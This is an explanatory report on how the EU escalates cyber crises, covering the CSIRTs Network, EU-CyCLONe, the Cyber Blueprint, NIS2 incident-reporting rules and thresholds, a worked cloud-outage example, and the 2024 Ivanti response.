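# The EU CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe and the Cyber Blueprint: how Europe escalates cyber crises, and whether AI emergencies could be handled the same way

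## What is the EU's cyber crisis system and how did it grow?

The European Union's cyber crisis system is a set of laws, networks and plans through which member states share information about serious cyber incidents and coordinate their responses. It has three levels. At the technical level, national response teams deal with the attack itself. At the operational level, national crisis managers work out how far the damage reaches and what to do about it. At the political level, ministers take the decisions that need their authority. The EU built the system in stages between 2016 and 2025. Most of the power still lies with national governments. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) says member states have "primary responsibility" for responding to any incident that affects them.

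The November 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration give an idea of how the levels divide the work. According to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*, hackers reached dozens of internet-exposed refrigeration devices and reset the controls to defrost. The attacks affected 13 SuperValu branches in Ireland and 23 ICA shops in Sweden, eight of which had to throw food away. Xinhua's *EU says supermarket cyberattacks not isolated, investigations ongoing* (2026) listed seven affected EU countries: Ireland, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Estonia and Finland. UNN's *EU will check supermarkets’ readiness for cyberattacks* (2026), which relays a Politico story, counted at least six and left out Finland, where the retailer Kesko had found unusual temperatures in a few shops but had not yet established the cause.

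National teams do the technical work on such an incident. Poland's team, for instance, confirmed that the attackers had also targeted two devices there, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over cyberattacks on refrigeration systems*. The operational level became involved on the morning of 3 November, the day after the main wave, when the European Commission convened two meetings. One was for EU agencies and Commission departments, and the other was for national authorities through EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. The political level is the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. If a crisis grows large enough, the Council can run the response through its Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), a set of arrangements for major crises of any kind. Christophe Hansen, the commissioner for agriculture and food, said the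 attacks would go to the Security College, which is a forum of the Commission and separate from the Council.

### The institutions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires every member state to have one or more computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which monitor threats, handle incidents and help the organisations under attack. Each state must also name a single point of contact to link its authorities with those of other member states and, where appropriate, with the Commission and ENISA. It must have at least one cyber crisis management authority for incidents too big for routine handling. The CSIRTs of all member states meet in the CSIRTs Network, and the crisis management authorities meet in EU-CyCLONe.

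ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, provides the secretariat of both networks, organises exercises and receives information about significant cross-border incidents. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's own institutions, does for them roughly what a national CSIRT does for a country, and belongs to the CSIRTs Network alongside the national teams. The Commission, the EU's executive, is only an observer in the CSIRTs Network. It is normally an observer in EU-CyCLONe too, but becomes a full member when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident is likely to seriously affect services covered by NIS2.

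Europol, the EU's police agency, supports national forces against cybercrime, and its European Cybercrime Centre (EC3) contributes to ENISA's regular technical report on incidents and threats. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), assists the High Representative, who is the EU's chief diplomat and can propose a diplomatic response when an attack appears to come from abroad. The EEAS and the Commission together write the situation reports that ministers read when the IPCR is running. The government holding the Council's rotating Presidency usually decides whether to activate the IPCR, after consulting the Commission, the High Representative and, where appropriate, the affected states.

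According to CERT-EU's *EU Cyber Crisis Management 2.0*, the technical level is the busiest because it deals with every incident, small or big. Most incidents are never escalated beyond it.

### From the first directive to the 2025 Blueprint

The oldest part of the system is the CSIRTs Network, which links technical teams. It was created by the first directive on network and information security, Directive (EU) 2016/1148 (the NIS directive). National defences were uneven at the time, and the directive required each state to have a cybersecurity strategy, national capabilities and rules for the operators of essential services. The directive also created the Cooperation Group, where governments discuss policy.

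That left open who would do what if an incident became too large for technicians to handle alone. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, made the question urgent. In September of that year the Commission issued Recommendation (EU) 2017/1584, which soon became known as the Cyber Blueprint. It sorted the bodies involved into technical, operational and political levels and connected them to existing crisis arrangements such as the IPCR. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025), however, the member states never formally adopted it, which left it politically weak.

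The technical level had the CSIRTs Network and the political level had the Council, but the plan included no standing body to connect national crisis managers. In 2019, senior officials from national cybersecurity authorities, the Commission and ENISA took part in a tabletop exercise called Blue OLEx. According to ENISA's *Blue OLEx 2020* (2020), the exercise underlined the need for a layer between the technical and political ones.

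Two accounts of EU-CyCLONe's origin differ slightly but are compatible, and both credit national governments with the initiative. In Industrial Cyber's *EU, ENISA, member states join forces on Blue OLEx ’23 tabletop exercises* (2023), the network's Spanish chair traced it to a 2019 seminar in Madrid. In NCTV's *CyCLONe launched during Blue OLEx 2020* (2020), the Dutch security coordinator said France and Italy led the working group that designed it. The governments launched the network, then called CyCLONe, on 29 September 2020 at the second Blue OLEx, which the Netherlands hosted online.

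The 2016 directive left each state to decide which organisations counted as essential operators and, to a large extent, how they had to report incidents. NIS2, adopted in December 2022, replaced it. In the preamble, the European Union describes a "wide divergence" in how states had applied the old rules, which meant that companies working across borders faced conflicting demands and weak rules in one country could leave others exposed. As a general rule, NIS2 automatically covers medium-sized and larger organisations in the listed sectors, with exceptions that bring in some smaller ones.

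Governments had set up EU-CyCLONe among themselves two years before NIS2. The directive's larger change to crisis management was to give the network a basis in EU law, with a list of tasks, in Article 16. Article 9 required every state to have an authority to sit in the network and a national plan for large-scale incidents.

The networks could now exchange information and coordinate, but they had no shared resources to send to a state in trouble. The EU addressed this with the Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38, which it adopted in December 2024 and published the following month. The act provides for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, through which a state under attack can request incident response services. It also provides for Cross-Border Cyber Hubs, in which at least three member states detect threats together, and a mechanism to review major incidents afterwards.

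The 2017 Blueprint predated EU-CyCLONe, NIS2 and the Reserve, so the roles it set out no longer matched the bodies that would respond to a crisis. In May 2024 the Council called for a new version in the form of a Council recommendation, according to the European Commission's *EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025). The Commission proposed the text on 24 February 2025, and ministers adopted it on 6 June. Governments had not adopted the 2017 version themselves. The revised Blueprint kept the three levels and added the newer bodies to them.

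### Which parts are binding

The EU's legal instruments differ in how strictly they bind member states. A directive obliges states to reach a result but lets them choose how. Each state must write it into its own law, a step called transposition, and companies then follow the national law. A regulation applies directly in every member state once it takes effect, without transposition. A recommendation is not legally binding.

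The system mixes these kinds:

| Part of the system | Legal act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe, incident reporting | NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 | Binding on states, through national law |
| ENISA's mandate | Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881 | Binding directly |
| CERT-EU's mandate | Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841 | Binding directly on the EU's own bodies |
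| EU Cybersecurity Reserve, Cross-Border Cyber Hubs | Cyber Solidarity Act, Regulation (EU) 2025/38 | Binding directly |
| IPCR | Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993 | Binding |
| The plan of who does what in a crisis | Cyber Blueprint, Council Recommendation of June 2025 | Not binding |

NIS2 requires a cyber crisis management authority, which each state chooses when it transposes the directive into national law. Belgium gave the job to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium by royal decree. Another state can choose a ministry or split the work among several offices, provided it names a coordinator. States may also set stricter rules than NIS2 requires, so the law companies must follow still varies between countries, though less than under the 2016 directive.

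The Blueprint, by contrast, is not binding. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2025) list its adoption under "Non-legislative activities", and almost every instruction in it uses "should" where NIS2 uses "shall". Under the Blueprint, a national team that learns of a significant incident is "encouraged" to share it within the networks. Under Article 23(6) of NIS2, where appropriate, and particularly where the incident concerns two or more member states, national authorities must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. Some passages of the Blueprint repeat duties of this sort, which remain binding because they come from the directive.

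### Significant, cross-border and large-scale incidents

How far an incident escalates through the system depends partly on its type. NIS2 defines an incident broadly, as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that network and information systems provide. This can include a server crash as well as a break-in.

A *significant incident* is one serious enough that the affected organisation must report it, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Article 23(3) describes two kinds of harm. The first is severe disruption to the organisation's services or financial loss to it. The second is considerable damage, material or not, to other people or companies. An incident that could cause either kind of harm is treated the same as one that has. The text has neither "and" nor "or" between the two points, but the natural reading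 is that either is enough. Each concerns a different victim, and if both were required, a company whose own services had collapsed would not have to report it when others suffered little harm.

NIS2 uses the term *cross-border incident* but doesn't define it, so its meaning has to be inferred from the articles that use it. An organisation's early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the incident could have an impact across borders. If a significant incident does cross borders, the single points of contact must receive the relevant information in due time. The closest thing to a test is in Article 23(6), which refers to incidents that concern two or more member states. This is a low threshold, and a breach at one payment company with customers in Spain and Portugal would probably meet it, even if most people in both countries didn't notice.

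The threshold for a *large-scale incident* is higher. This class matters most for crisis management because EU-CyCLONe exists to handle it. Under Article 6(7), whose definition comes from the 2017 Blueprint, an incident is large-scale if it causes more disruption than a member state is able to handle, or if it has a "significant impact" on two or more of them.

The definition of a large-scale incident joins its two conditions with "or", so an attack confined to a single country qualifies if that country cannot cope, and an attack that hits two countries hard qualifies even if both can cope without help. Press accounts often write "and" instead, which would require an incident to meet both conditions. EU-CyCLONe would then have to wait for an incident that was both international and beyond some government's means.

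Shops threw away food in the refrigeration attacks, but Delhaize was soon fully operational again, so it is difficult to argue that the attacks met the stricter test of exceeding a state's capacity to respond. They could still count as large-scale under the second test if disruption at a few dozen shops is a "significant impact" on a country, but Article 6 does not say how to measure that. In the 2025 Blueprint, the Council of the European Union asked EU-CyCLONe to agree on a common severity scale by June 2027. The scale is to take account of the number of organisations affected, the effect on services, and the financial and political damage. Until it exists, two governments can rate the same incident differently.

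The Blueprint places the *cyber crisis* above these classes. It is a large-scale incident that has escalated until the EU's internal market cannot function properly, or until it poses serious risks to public security and safety in several member states or the Union as a whole. The Blueprint's definitions are also broader than those of NIS2 because they apply to every sector and organisation, so an attack on businesses outside the directive can still count as large-scale under the Blueprint.

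## What must an organisation report, to whom and by when?

Much of the information that national teams and crisis managers share comes from the organisations under attack. Article 23 of NIS2 sets out what those organisations must report, starting with a warning within 24 hours. It also governs what national authorities then pass on to other countries and to ENISA.

### Who reports, and in which country

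NIS2 places the reporting duty on "essential and important entities", the two classes of organisation it covers. Essential entities are, broadly, the larger organisations in the most critical sectors, such as energy, transport and health. Most other organisations it covers are important entities. Authorities supervise essential entities more closely, but the reporting duty is the same for both.

An organisation reports to its national CSIRT or, in some countries, to a competent authority, the regulator that enforces NIS2. The regulator must forward the report to the CSIRT on receipt. Most organisations report in the country where they are established. Telecoms operators come under every state where they provide services. Cloud companies, data centres, online marketplaces and similar digital businesses answer only to the state where they make most of their cybersecurity decisions. If no EU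 country fits that description, they answer to the state where they run their security operations or, failing that, the state where they have the establishment with the most employees. A digital company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services. If it doesn't, any state where it does business can take legal action against it.

Where appropriate, organisations must also warn customers when an incident is likely to harm their service. Article 30 lets anyone report voluntarily, including companies outside NIS2 and those that had only a near miss. Reporting voluntarily creates no extra obligations, though authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

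### The reports and the clock

The deadlines run from the moment an organisation becomes "aware" of a significant incident, but Article 23 doesn't explain what "aware" means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which applies to digital companies, explains it in the preamble. A company that notices something suspicious, or hears of it from a customer, an authority or a journalist, must assess it in a timely manner. It counts as aware once the assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred, so an unexplained alarm doesn't start the deadlines. A company could gain time by investigating slowly, and the only safeguard is the requirement that the assessment be "timely", which has no fixed time limit.

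| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could have a cross-border impact |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates to the early warning, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any available indicators of compromise |
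| Intermediate report | When the CSIRT or competent authority asks for one | Relevant status updates |
| Final report | One month after submitting the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the measures taken and, where applicable, the cross-border impact |

Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address an intruder used, which other organisations can look for in their own systems.

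The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start at the same moment. The month for the final report starts when the organisation submits its notification, so notifying early brings the final deadline forward. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of finishing its handling of the incident. Trust service providers, such as companies that issue electronic signature certificates, have only 24 hours to submit the full notification when an incident affects their trust services.

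According to *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, which reproduces the directive's recitals, the early warning should contain only the information needed to make the CSIRT aware of the incident and let the organisation seek help. States should also make sure that reporting doesn't pull staff away from dealing with the incident.

The CSIRT or competent authority must respond to the organisation without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning. It must give initial feedback and, if asked, advice on containing the damage. If the incident looks criminal, it must also explain how to report it to the police. Reporting does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but failing to report can lead to a fine. Under Article 34, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, whichever is higher, and at least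 €7 million or 1.4% for important ones.

### When is a digital company's incident significant?

The general test of severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others, leaves a lot to judgment. NIS2 required the Commission to make this test more precise for digital companies, whose services often cross borders. The resulting regulation entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers* (2024).

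Some of its criteria apply to every type of company it covers. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. The same goes for the theft of trade secrets, a death, or considerable damage to someone's health. A break-in that looks malicious also qualifies if it could lead to severe disruption, even if it has not disrupted anything yet. The Commission gives the example of an attacker who gains access in order to disrupt services later.

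Further thresholds depend on the type of service:

| Type of provider | Complete outage | Limited availability |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name (DNS) services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour |
| Registries of top-level domains such as .eu | Any length | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour |
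| Cloud services, content delivery networks, managed IT and security services | More than 30 minutes | More than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour |
| Data centres | Any length | More than an hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length, for more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million, whichever is smaller | Any length, for the same number of users |

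An incident is significant if it meets any one criterion. Planned maintenance never counts as a significant incident. For a cloud service, a malicious compromise of data related to the service is significant whatever its size, while an accidental one must affect more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them.

The rules are quite strict for some companies. Read literally, the regulation requires a search engine to report even a two-minute outage that affects 6% of its European users, because it sets no minimum duration. Elsewhere, the Commission loosened its first draft after the consultation by raising the thresholds for several types of provider, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*.

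Hospitals, power companies and most other organisations under NIS2 have no EU-wide numerical thresholds for reporting. The Commission may set them but doesn't have to. Until it does, these organisations rely on the general test and any guidance from their own country, so the same hospital outage could be reportable in one country and not in another.

### A cloud outage on a Friday evening

An imaginary cloud storage company has its main establishment in Belgium and 400,000 users in the EU. Its turnover last year was €8 million. At 18:10 on Friday 6 March 2026, its service starts to fail, and 32,000 users can't open their files. The engineer on call receives an alert at 18:40.

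The service is still running for everyone else, so the 30-minute rule for complete outages doesn't apply. The threshold is instead 5% of users, or 20,000 people, for more than an hour. The company must measure from the start of the disruption if it can establish when that was, and it appears from its logs to have been 18:10. The incident becomes significant just after 19:10, before anyone has counted the affected users. The company becomes aware of it at 20:00, when the team confirms the numbers.

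The early warning is due by 20:00 on Saturday and the notification by 20:00 on Monday, since Article 23 makes no exception for weekends. A lawyer might argue that the notification is due on Tuesday, because the EU's general rules on time limits require any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, but it would be unwise to plan on that. The company must report even though its engineers restore the service at 23:30 on Friday.

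The organisation sends the early warning at 10:00 on Saturday, writing that it sees no sign of an attack but that customers in France and Luxembourg may have lost access. The Belgian authorities should reply by 10:00 on Sunday if they can. The organisation submits the notification on Monday afternoon, 9 March, and must then submit the final report by 9 April.

The outage meets the user threshold but not the financial one. Five per cent of €8 million is €400,000, which is below €500,000 and so becomes the company's financial threshold. The outage costs it €365,000, made up of €45,000 in overtime, €60,000 for outside investigators, €170,000 in compensation to customers and €90,000 in lost revenue. Fines, insurance premiums and the cost of improving the system afterwards don't count.

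If the outage had lasted only 50 minutes at the same cost, it would have met neither threshold. But if the same faulty software update then caused another short outage in May, costing €60,000, the company would have to report. Under the regulation, incidents count as one if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and together exceed the financial limit, as these two would at a combined €425,000.

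For any company with a turnover above €10 million, the limit is €500,000. That is a large sum for a company just above that threshold but only 0.01% of turnover for a provider with annual sales of €5 billion. Such a provider will reach the limit quickly in almost any serious outage.

### From the national authority to ENISA

In the example, customers in France and Luxembourg lost access to their files. Under Article 23(6), the Belgian authorities would be expected to contact both countries and ENISA, while protecting the company's commercial interests and keeping the information it provided confidential.

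Article 23 is much looser about authorities passing on incidents than about organisations reporting them. An organisation has 24 hours, while an authority must act "without undue delay", with no limit in hours. The authority's duty also applies only "where appropriate", which leaves it some room to decide that an incident is not worth passing on.

ENISA learns about everything else from statistical summaries. Every three months, each single point of contact sends it aggregated, anonymised data on the incidents, threats and near misses that organisations have reported. Every six months, ENISA reports its findings to the CSIRTs Network and the Cooperation Group. The summaries can reveal trends but are no use in a live crisis, because an incident at the start of a quarter may not appear in one for three months.

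### What do member states actually report?

In Special Report 19/2026, the European Court of Auditors (2026), which checks how effectively the EU spends its money, examined the EU's response to serious cyber incidents from 2022 to 2025. The auditors visited only Ireland, Greece and Italy, so their findings can show how reporting goes wrong but can't be assumed to apply to all 27 member states.

According to press accounts of the report, member states reported 1,276 incidents to ENISA in 2024, while about 4,800 appeared in open sources such as news articles and attackers' announcements. States reported three significant cross-border incidents in 2022, none in 2023, two in 2024 and 14 in 2025. CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say* reports that no state has reported a large-scale incident since 2016.

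In the auditors' clearest example, a ransomware attack on a technology provider for the aviation industry disrupted airports in Brussels, Berlin, Dublin and elsewhere in September 2025. CNA reports that none of the affected states notified ENISA or the other members. The attack was in the news, but the other states lacked the information that a notification should contain, such as the likely cause and the indicators of compromise.

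The gap between 1,276 and 4,800 is harder to interpret because the two figures cover different sets of incidents. Open sources include attacks on organisations outside NIS2 and attacks too small to be significant. In ENISA's threat report for the year to June 2025, about 77% of incidents were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and only 2% of the incidents caused by political activists disrupted a service. Most of these would never have needed a report. Official reports, meanwhile, include technical failures and human errors that never reach the press. The overlap between the two sets could be small, in which case each would be missing many of the incidents in the other.

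The gap looks even wider in a newer count. ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2026* analysed 8,257 incidents in 2025, according to *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). This is weak evidence that attacks rose by 70% in a year, because the count also depends on how many sources ENISA searched and what it chose to include.

The rise from two cross-border reports to 14 could also have several causes. NIS2 took effect in October 2024, so 2025 was its first full year, when it covered more organisations and more authorities were used to the procedure. There may also have been more serious attacks. Fourteen reports are too few to show which of these caused the rise.

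The lack of large-scale incidents may partly reflect how the term is defined. CNA says the label applies to any attack that affects at least two members, which is looser than the NIS2 definition. Without a common severity scale, a government can always decide that the impact fell short. Still, it is hard to believe that no incident in ten years qualified.

Incident counts also don't show how many organisations each incident affects. EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, based on a database of publicly known attacks, found that the number of separate operations against EU targets fell slightly in 2025 while the number of targets affected rose. Many operations stayed below the large-scale threshold but together strained the system. An attack on a shared supplier may appear as one incident in one country's figures, as 40 in another's if every customer reports it, and not at all in a third's.

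### Why so few reports?

Late transposition is the most concrete of the proposed causes. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and most missed the date. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states that November and sent formal warnings to 19 in May 2025. CNA reports that the Commission referred France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain to the EU Court of Justice in July 2026.

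A manufacturer or waste company newly covered by NIS2 does not have to report anything under the directive until its country passes a law implementing it. The government may also not have decided which office will receive the reports.

Transposition can't explain all the failures, however. Belgium's NIS2 law had been in force for 11 months when the attack disrupted Brussels airport, and CNA lists Belgium among the affected states. Some of the failures must come from how authorities handle information once they have it.

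Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports two further causes from the audit. The CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe have never formally defined how they work together, and national security laws restrict what states can share. The Commission welcomed the report and promised to examine its recommendations.

The Commission had already proposed a bigger role for ENISA in January 2026, along with targeted changes to NIS2. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, describe the plan as turning the agency into a hub for shared situational awareness. They doubt its premise that better operational structures can close the gaps, and they question its use of large-scale incidents as the main test. The reporting figures give some support to their scepticism, because improvements that apply only to large-scale incidents will have little effect if states never label an incident large-scale.

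### One incident, several laws

NIS2 is one of several EU laws that may require a report on the same event. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom | Deadlines |
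|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities: significant incidents | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the notification |
| GDPR | Organisations in control of personal data: breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| DORA | Financial firms: major incidents affecting their technology | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major and at most 24 hours after becoming aware, 72 hours after that first notice, then one month after the intermediate report |
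| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | A designated CSIRT and ENISA together | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability or one month after the notification for an incident |

The AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving AI systems.

Financial firms mostly avoid reporting the same incident twice, because DORA replaces the NIS2 reporting rules for them. The financial supervisors now publish statistics on the reports, and PwC Plus' *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers their first annual overview.

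Other companies get no such relief. If the Belgian cloud company's outage also involved the loss of personal data, it would have to inform the customers for whom it holds the data, and each customer would have to decide whether to notify a data protection authority. A bank among those customers might have to report the outage to its supervisor under DORA, on a shorter deadline than the cloud company's. A single fault could produce dozens of reports to different offices, in different formats, without any office seeing them all.

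The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Unlike under NIS2, a manufacturer's report goes to the CSIRT and ENISA at the same time, through a shared platform, with narrow exceptions for sensitive cases. ENISA therefore doesn't have to wait for a national authority to decide that an incident is worth passing on, the step that went wrong in the airport case. But the duty covers only products, so an attack that exploits a weak password rather than a software flaw may never be reported to ENISA this way.

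### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. ENISA would run it. A company would submit its information once, and the system would send it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some related laws. Under the GDPR, companies would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

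Companies must keep filing separately under each law until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the entry point and ENISA builds it. The entry point is distinct from the Cyber Resilience Act's platform, which has a similar name, although ENISA could build one on top of the other.

A single form would save companies work while their staff are busy with the incident, and it might produce more reports if some companies currently don't report because the rules are confusing. It would do less to fix the weakness that the auditors found in the airport case, where the missing step was between governments. How much it would help there depends on how much of each report the authorities and ENISA would be allowed to see.

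## How do national technical teams work together?

When a company reports an incident, its national CSIRT can warn its counterparts in other countries, mainly through the CSIRTs Network. Under Article 15 of NIS2, the network is meant to build trust between the teams and promote "swift and effective operational cooperation". It can't give its members orders and has no technicians of its own to send, so it depends on what the national teams contribute.

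### Members and tasks

Every member state has at least one team in the network, and some have more. The EU CSIRTs Network lists publications from two teams each in Spain and Luxembourg. The Commission is an observer, which leaves cooperation on live incidents to the people handling them. ENISA runs the secretariat and must actively help the teams cooperate.

Much of the network's work under Article 15 is routine. The teams exchange information about incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). They share tools and working methods, and they make sure their systems can read each other's data. They also tell each other what they can do, so a team that needs help knows whom to ask.

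Other tasks begin with a request. A team whose country may be affected by an incident can ask the others to share and discuss what they know about it. A team dealing with an incident at home can ask the network to discuss a coordinated response and, where possible, implement it. Under the 2017 Blueprint (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017), the teams could discuss a coordinated response and, where possible, "identify" one. NIS2 expects them to carry it out as well, though still only "where possible".

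Article 11 of NIS2 requires each team to help other members that ask, but only within its own capacities and competences, so a small team handling its own emergency can refuse. Under Article 7 of the Cybersecurity Act, ENISA can also help on request, including by supporting the voluntary sharing of technical solutions between member states.

Each state names a CSIRT to act as a go-between for the manufacturer of a product and anyone who finds a flaw in it, so that the manufacturer can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The network also helps these coordinating teams when a flaw could have a significant impact in more than one country.

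### Daily practice

The teams keep in touch through secure platforms that ENISA hosts and pays for. According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the secretariat manages access to these tools, keeps information flowing 24 hours a day, writes reports and contacts manufacturers and security researchers about particular vulnerabilities. The teams also held three plenary meetings in person in 2025, in Brussels, Kraków and Copenhagen.

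Under the network's standard operating procedures, the teams have several "cooperation modes" and can work together more closely when a threat looks serious. ENISA supports the network in every mode and gave it extra help in 2025 with specific events and vulnerabilities. According to CERT-EU, the network should also advise EU-CyCLONe when an incident may be large-scale. The two networks still have no formal agreement on how to work together.

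Teams share some information directly between their computer systems. One common tool is MISP, an open-source platform that CIRCL, a Luxembourg response team, helps to develop. A team creates an "event" containing the indicators of compromise from one attack, such as internet addresses and malicious files. Another team can import the event and search for the same indicators in its own country, without retyping them from an email.

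The teams appear to use the shared platforms regularly. ENISA reports that use in 2025 was 81.3% in the CSIRTs Network and 63.4% in EU-CyCLONe, both above the 60% target. The two networks also held five joint sessions instead of the planned two, and their first joint exercise on operating procedures. These figures measure activity, so a team that logged in every day and read everything but contributed nothing would still make the platform look well used.

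ENISA reports that 24 member states, 13 more than before, contributed through the two networks to its joint cyber assessment report, a regular analysis of threats and incidents. This is a better sign of cooperation than platform use, because the states had to supply information, but it doesn't show that they tell each other about attacks on the day they happen.

### How far may a warning travel?

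A team is more likely to share details of an attack if it can control who sees them. The usual method is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender puts on information to say how far the recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. Its 2022 version has these labels:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
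|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose a Finnish team finds an intruder in a hospital's systems and wants to warn the CSIRTs Network. It could mark the hospital's name and the details of the break-in TLP:RED, and the intruder's internet address TLP:AMBER. A Portuguese team could then pass the address to the hospitals it serves, but couldn't tell them which hospital the attacker had hit. It would have to ask the Finnish team before publishing the address.

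The protocol depends on trust. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), the current Cyber Blueprint, describes it as an informal non-disclosure agreement. A team that breaks it risks receiving less information in future. Classified information falls under separate, binding rules and must be handled on approved systems.

A strict label can also keep a warning from the companies that need it to defend themselves, because the recipient can't pass a TLP:RED warning on to them. Splitting a report into parts with different labels, as in the Finnish example, reduces this problem but takes time that a busy team may not have.

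### The Ivanti case

The attacks on Ivanti products in early 2024 are one of the better documented cases. Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that lets employees reach their organisation's internal network from outside. It is an attractive target because whoever controls it may be able to get into the systems behind it.

A private security firm, Volexity, made the first discovery when it noticed suspicious movement in a customer's network in early December 2023 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024). It reported two vulnerabilities on 10 January 2024. One let an attacker get past the login check, and the other let an administrator run commands on the device. Together, they let an outsider with no password take control. Ivanti published its own warning the same day, with a temporary workaround but no patch.

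National teams reacted quickly. CIRCL issued its first advisory on 10 January, marked TLP:CLEAR, and on 15 January added that attackers were exploiting gateways in Luxembourg. It pointed readers to a MISP event containing the indicators Volexity had described, and alerted internet providers and other known contacts when it found vulnerable devices exposed to the internet. It also criticised the manufacturer for releasing patches slowly.

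CERT-EU updated its advice in *Critical Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024) as new facts emerged. The document's version history starts on 11 January. On 16 January CERT-EU added the patch schedule, which ran from the week of 22 January to the week of 19 February, depending on the software version. On 23 January it warned that the workaround could stop working if administrators sent new settings to the device. An organisation that had followed the original advice correctly could therefore have become vulnerable again without realising it.

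Ivanti disclosed two more vulnerabilities on 31 January, and CERT-EU updated its advisory that day. Patching was no longer enough for a device that an attacker might already have entered. CIRCL urged organisations to check, before and after patching, for signs that intruders had moved deeper into their networks.

ENISA and the network's members were meanwhile following the attacks together, and the members' advisories were collected on GitHub, according to Certego's *Ivanti Connect Secure zero-days now under mass exploitation*. The clearest joint action was the *Joint Statement on Ivanti Connect Secure and Ivanti Policy Secure Vulnerabilities*, which the European Commission, ENISA, CERT-EU, Europol and the CSIRTs Network issued on 6 February 2024. They told organisations to keep checking the advice of national teams and CERT-EU.

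Two days later Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability, and CERT-EU revised its advisory again on 9 February. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium issued version 3.0 of its *Warning* (2024) on 1 March, seven weeks after the first disclosure.

The joint statement appeared 27 days after the first disclosure and about three weeks after attackers had begun exploiting the flaws more widely, far too late to serve as an emergency warning. It mostly referred readers to advice that individual teams had already published, and it mainly helped by giving that advice more weight and drawing attention to the new flaws.

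The case is good evidence that national teams and CERT-EU can warn the public within a day, but much weaker evidence of what the network adds. The public documents don't show what the teams sent each other, and CIRCL credited its indicators to Volexity rather than to another national team. The teams may have exchanged far more in private, such as the addresses of compromised devices in each other's countries. That would have been the network's most useful contribution, but outsiders have no way to check whether it happened.

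### Do all the teams have the same capacity?

National teams differ in size, budget and experience. NIS2 requires each state to give its CSIRT adequate resources but sets no minimum number of staff. The members have a common way to assess themselves. ENISA's *CSIRT Maturity Framework* (2022) combines three steps of increasing maturity with an existing standard, SIM3, which covers a team's organisation, people, tools and processes. A team first assesses itself, and then other members of the network review the result. ENISA presents the framework as support for national efforts, not as a set of requirements. The network updated its own version in 2025.

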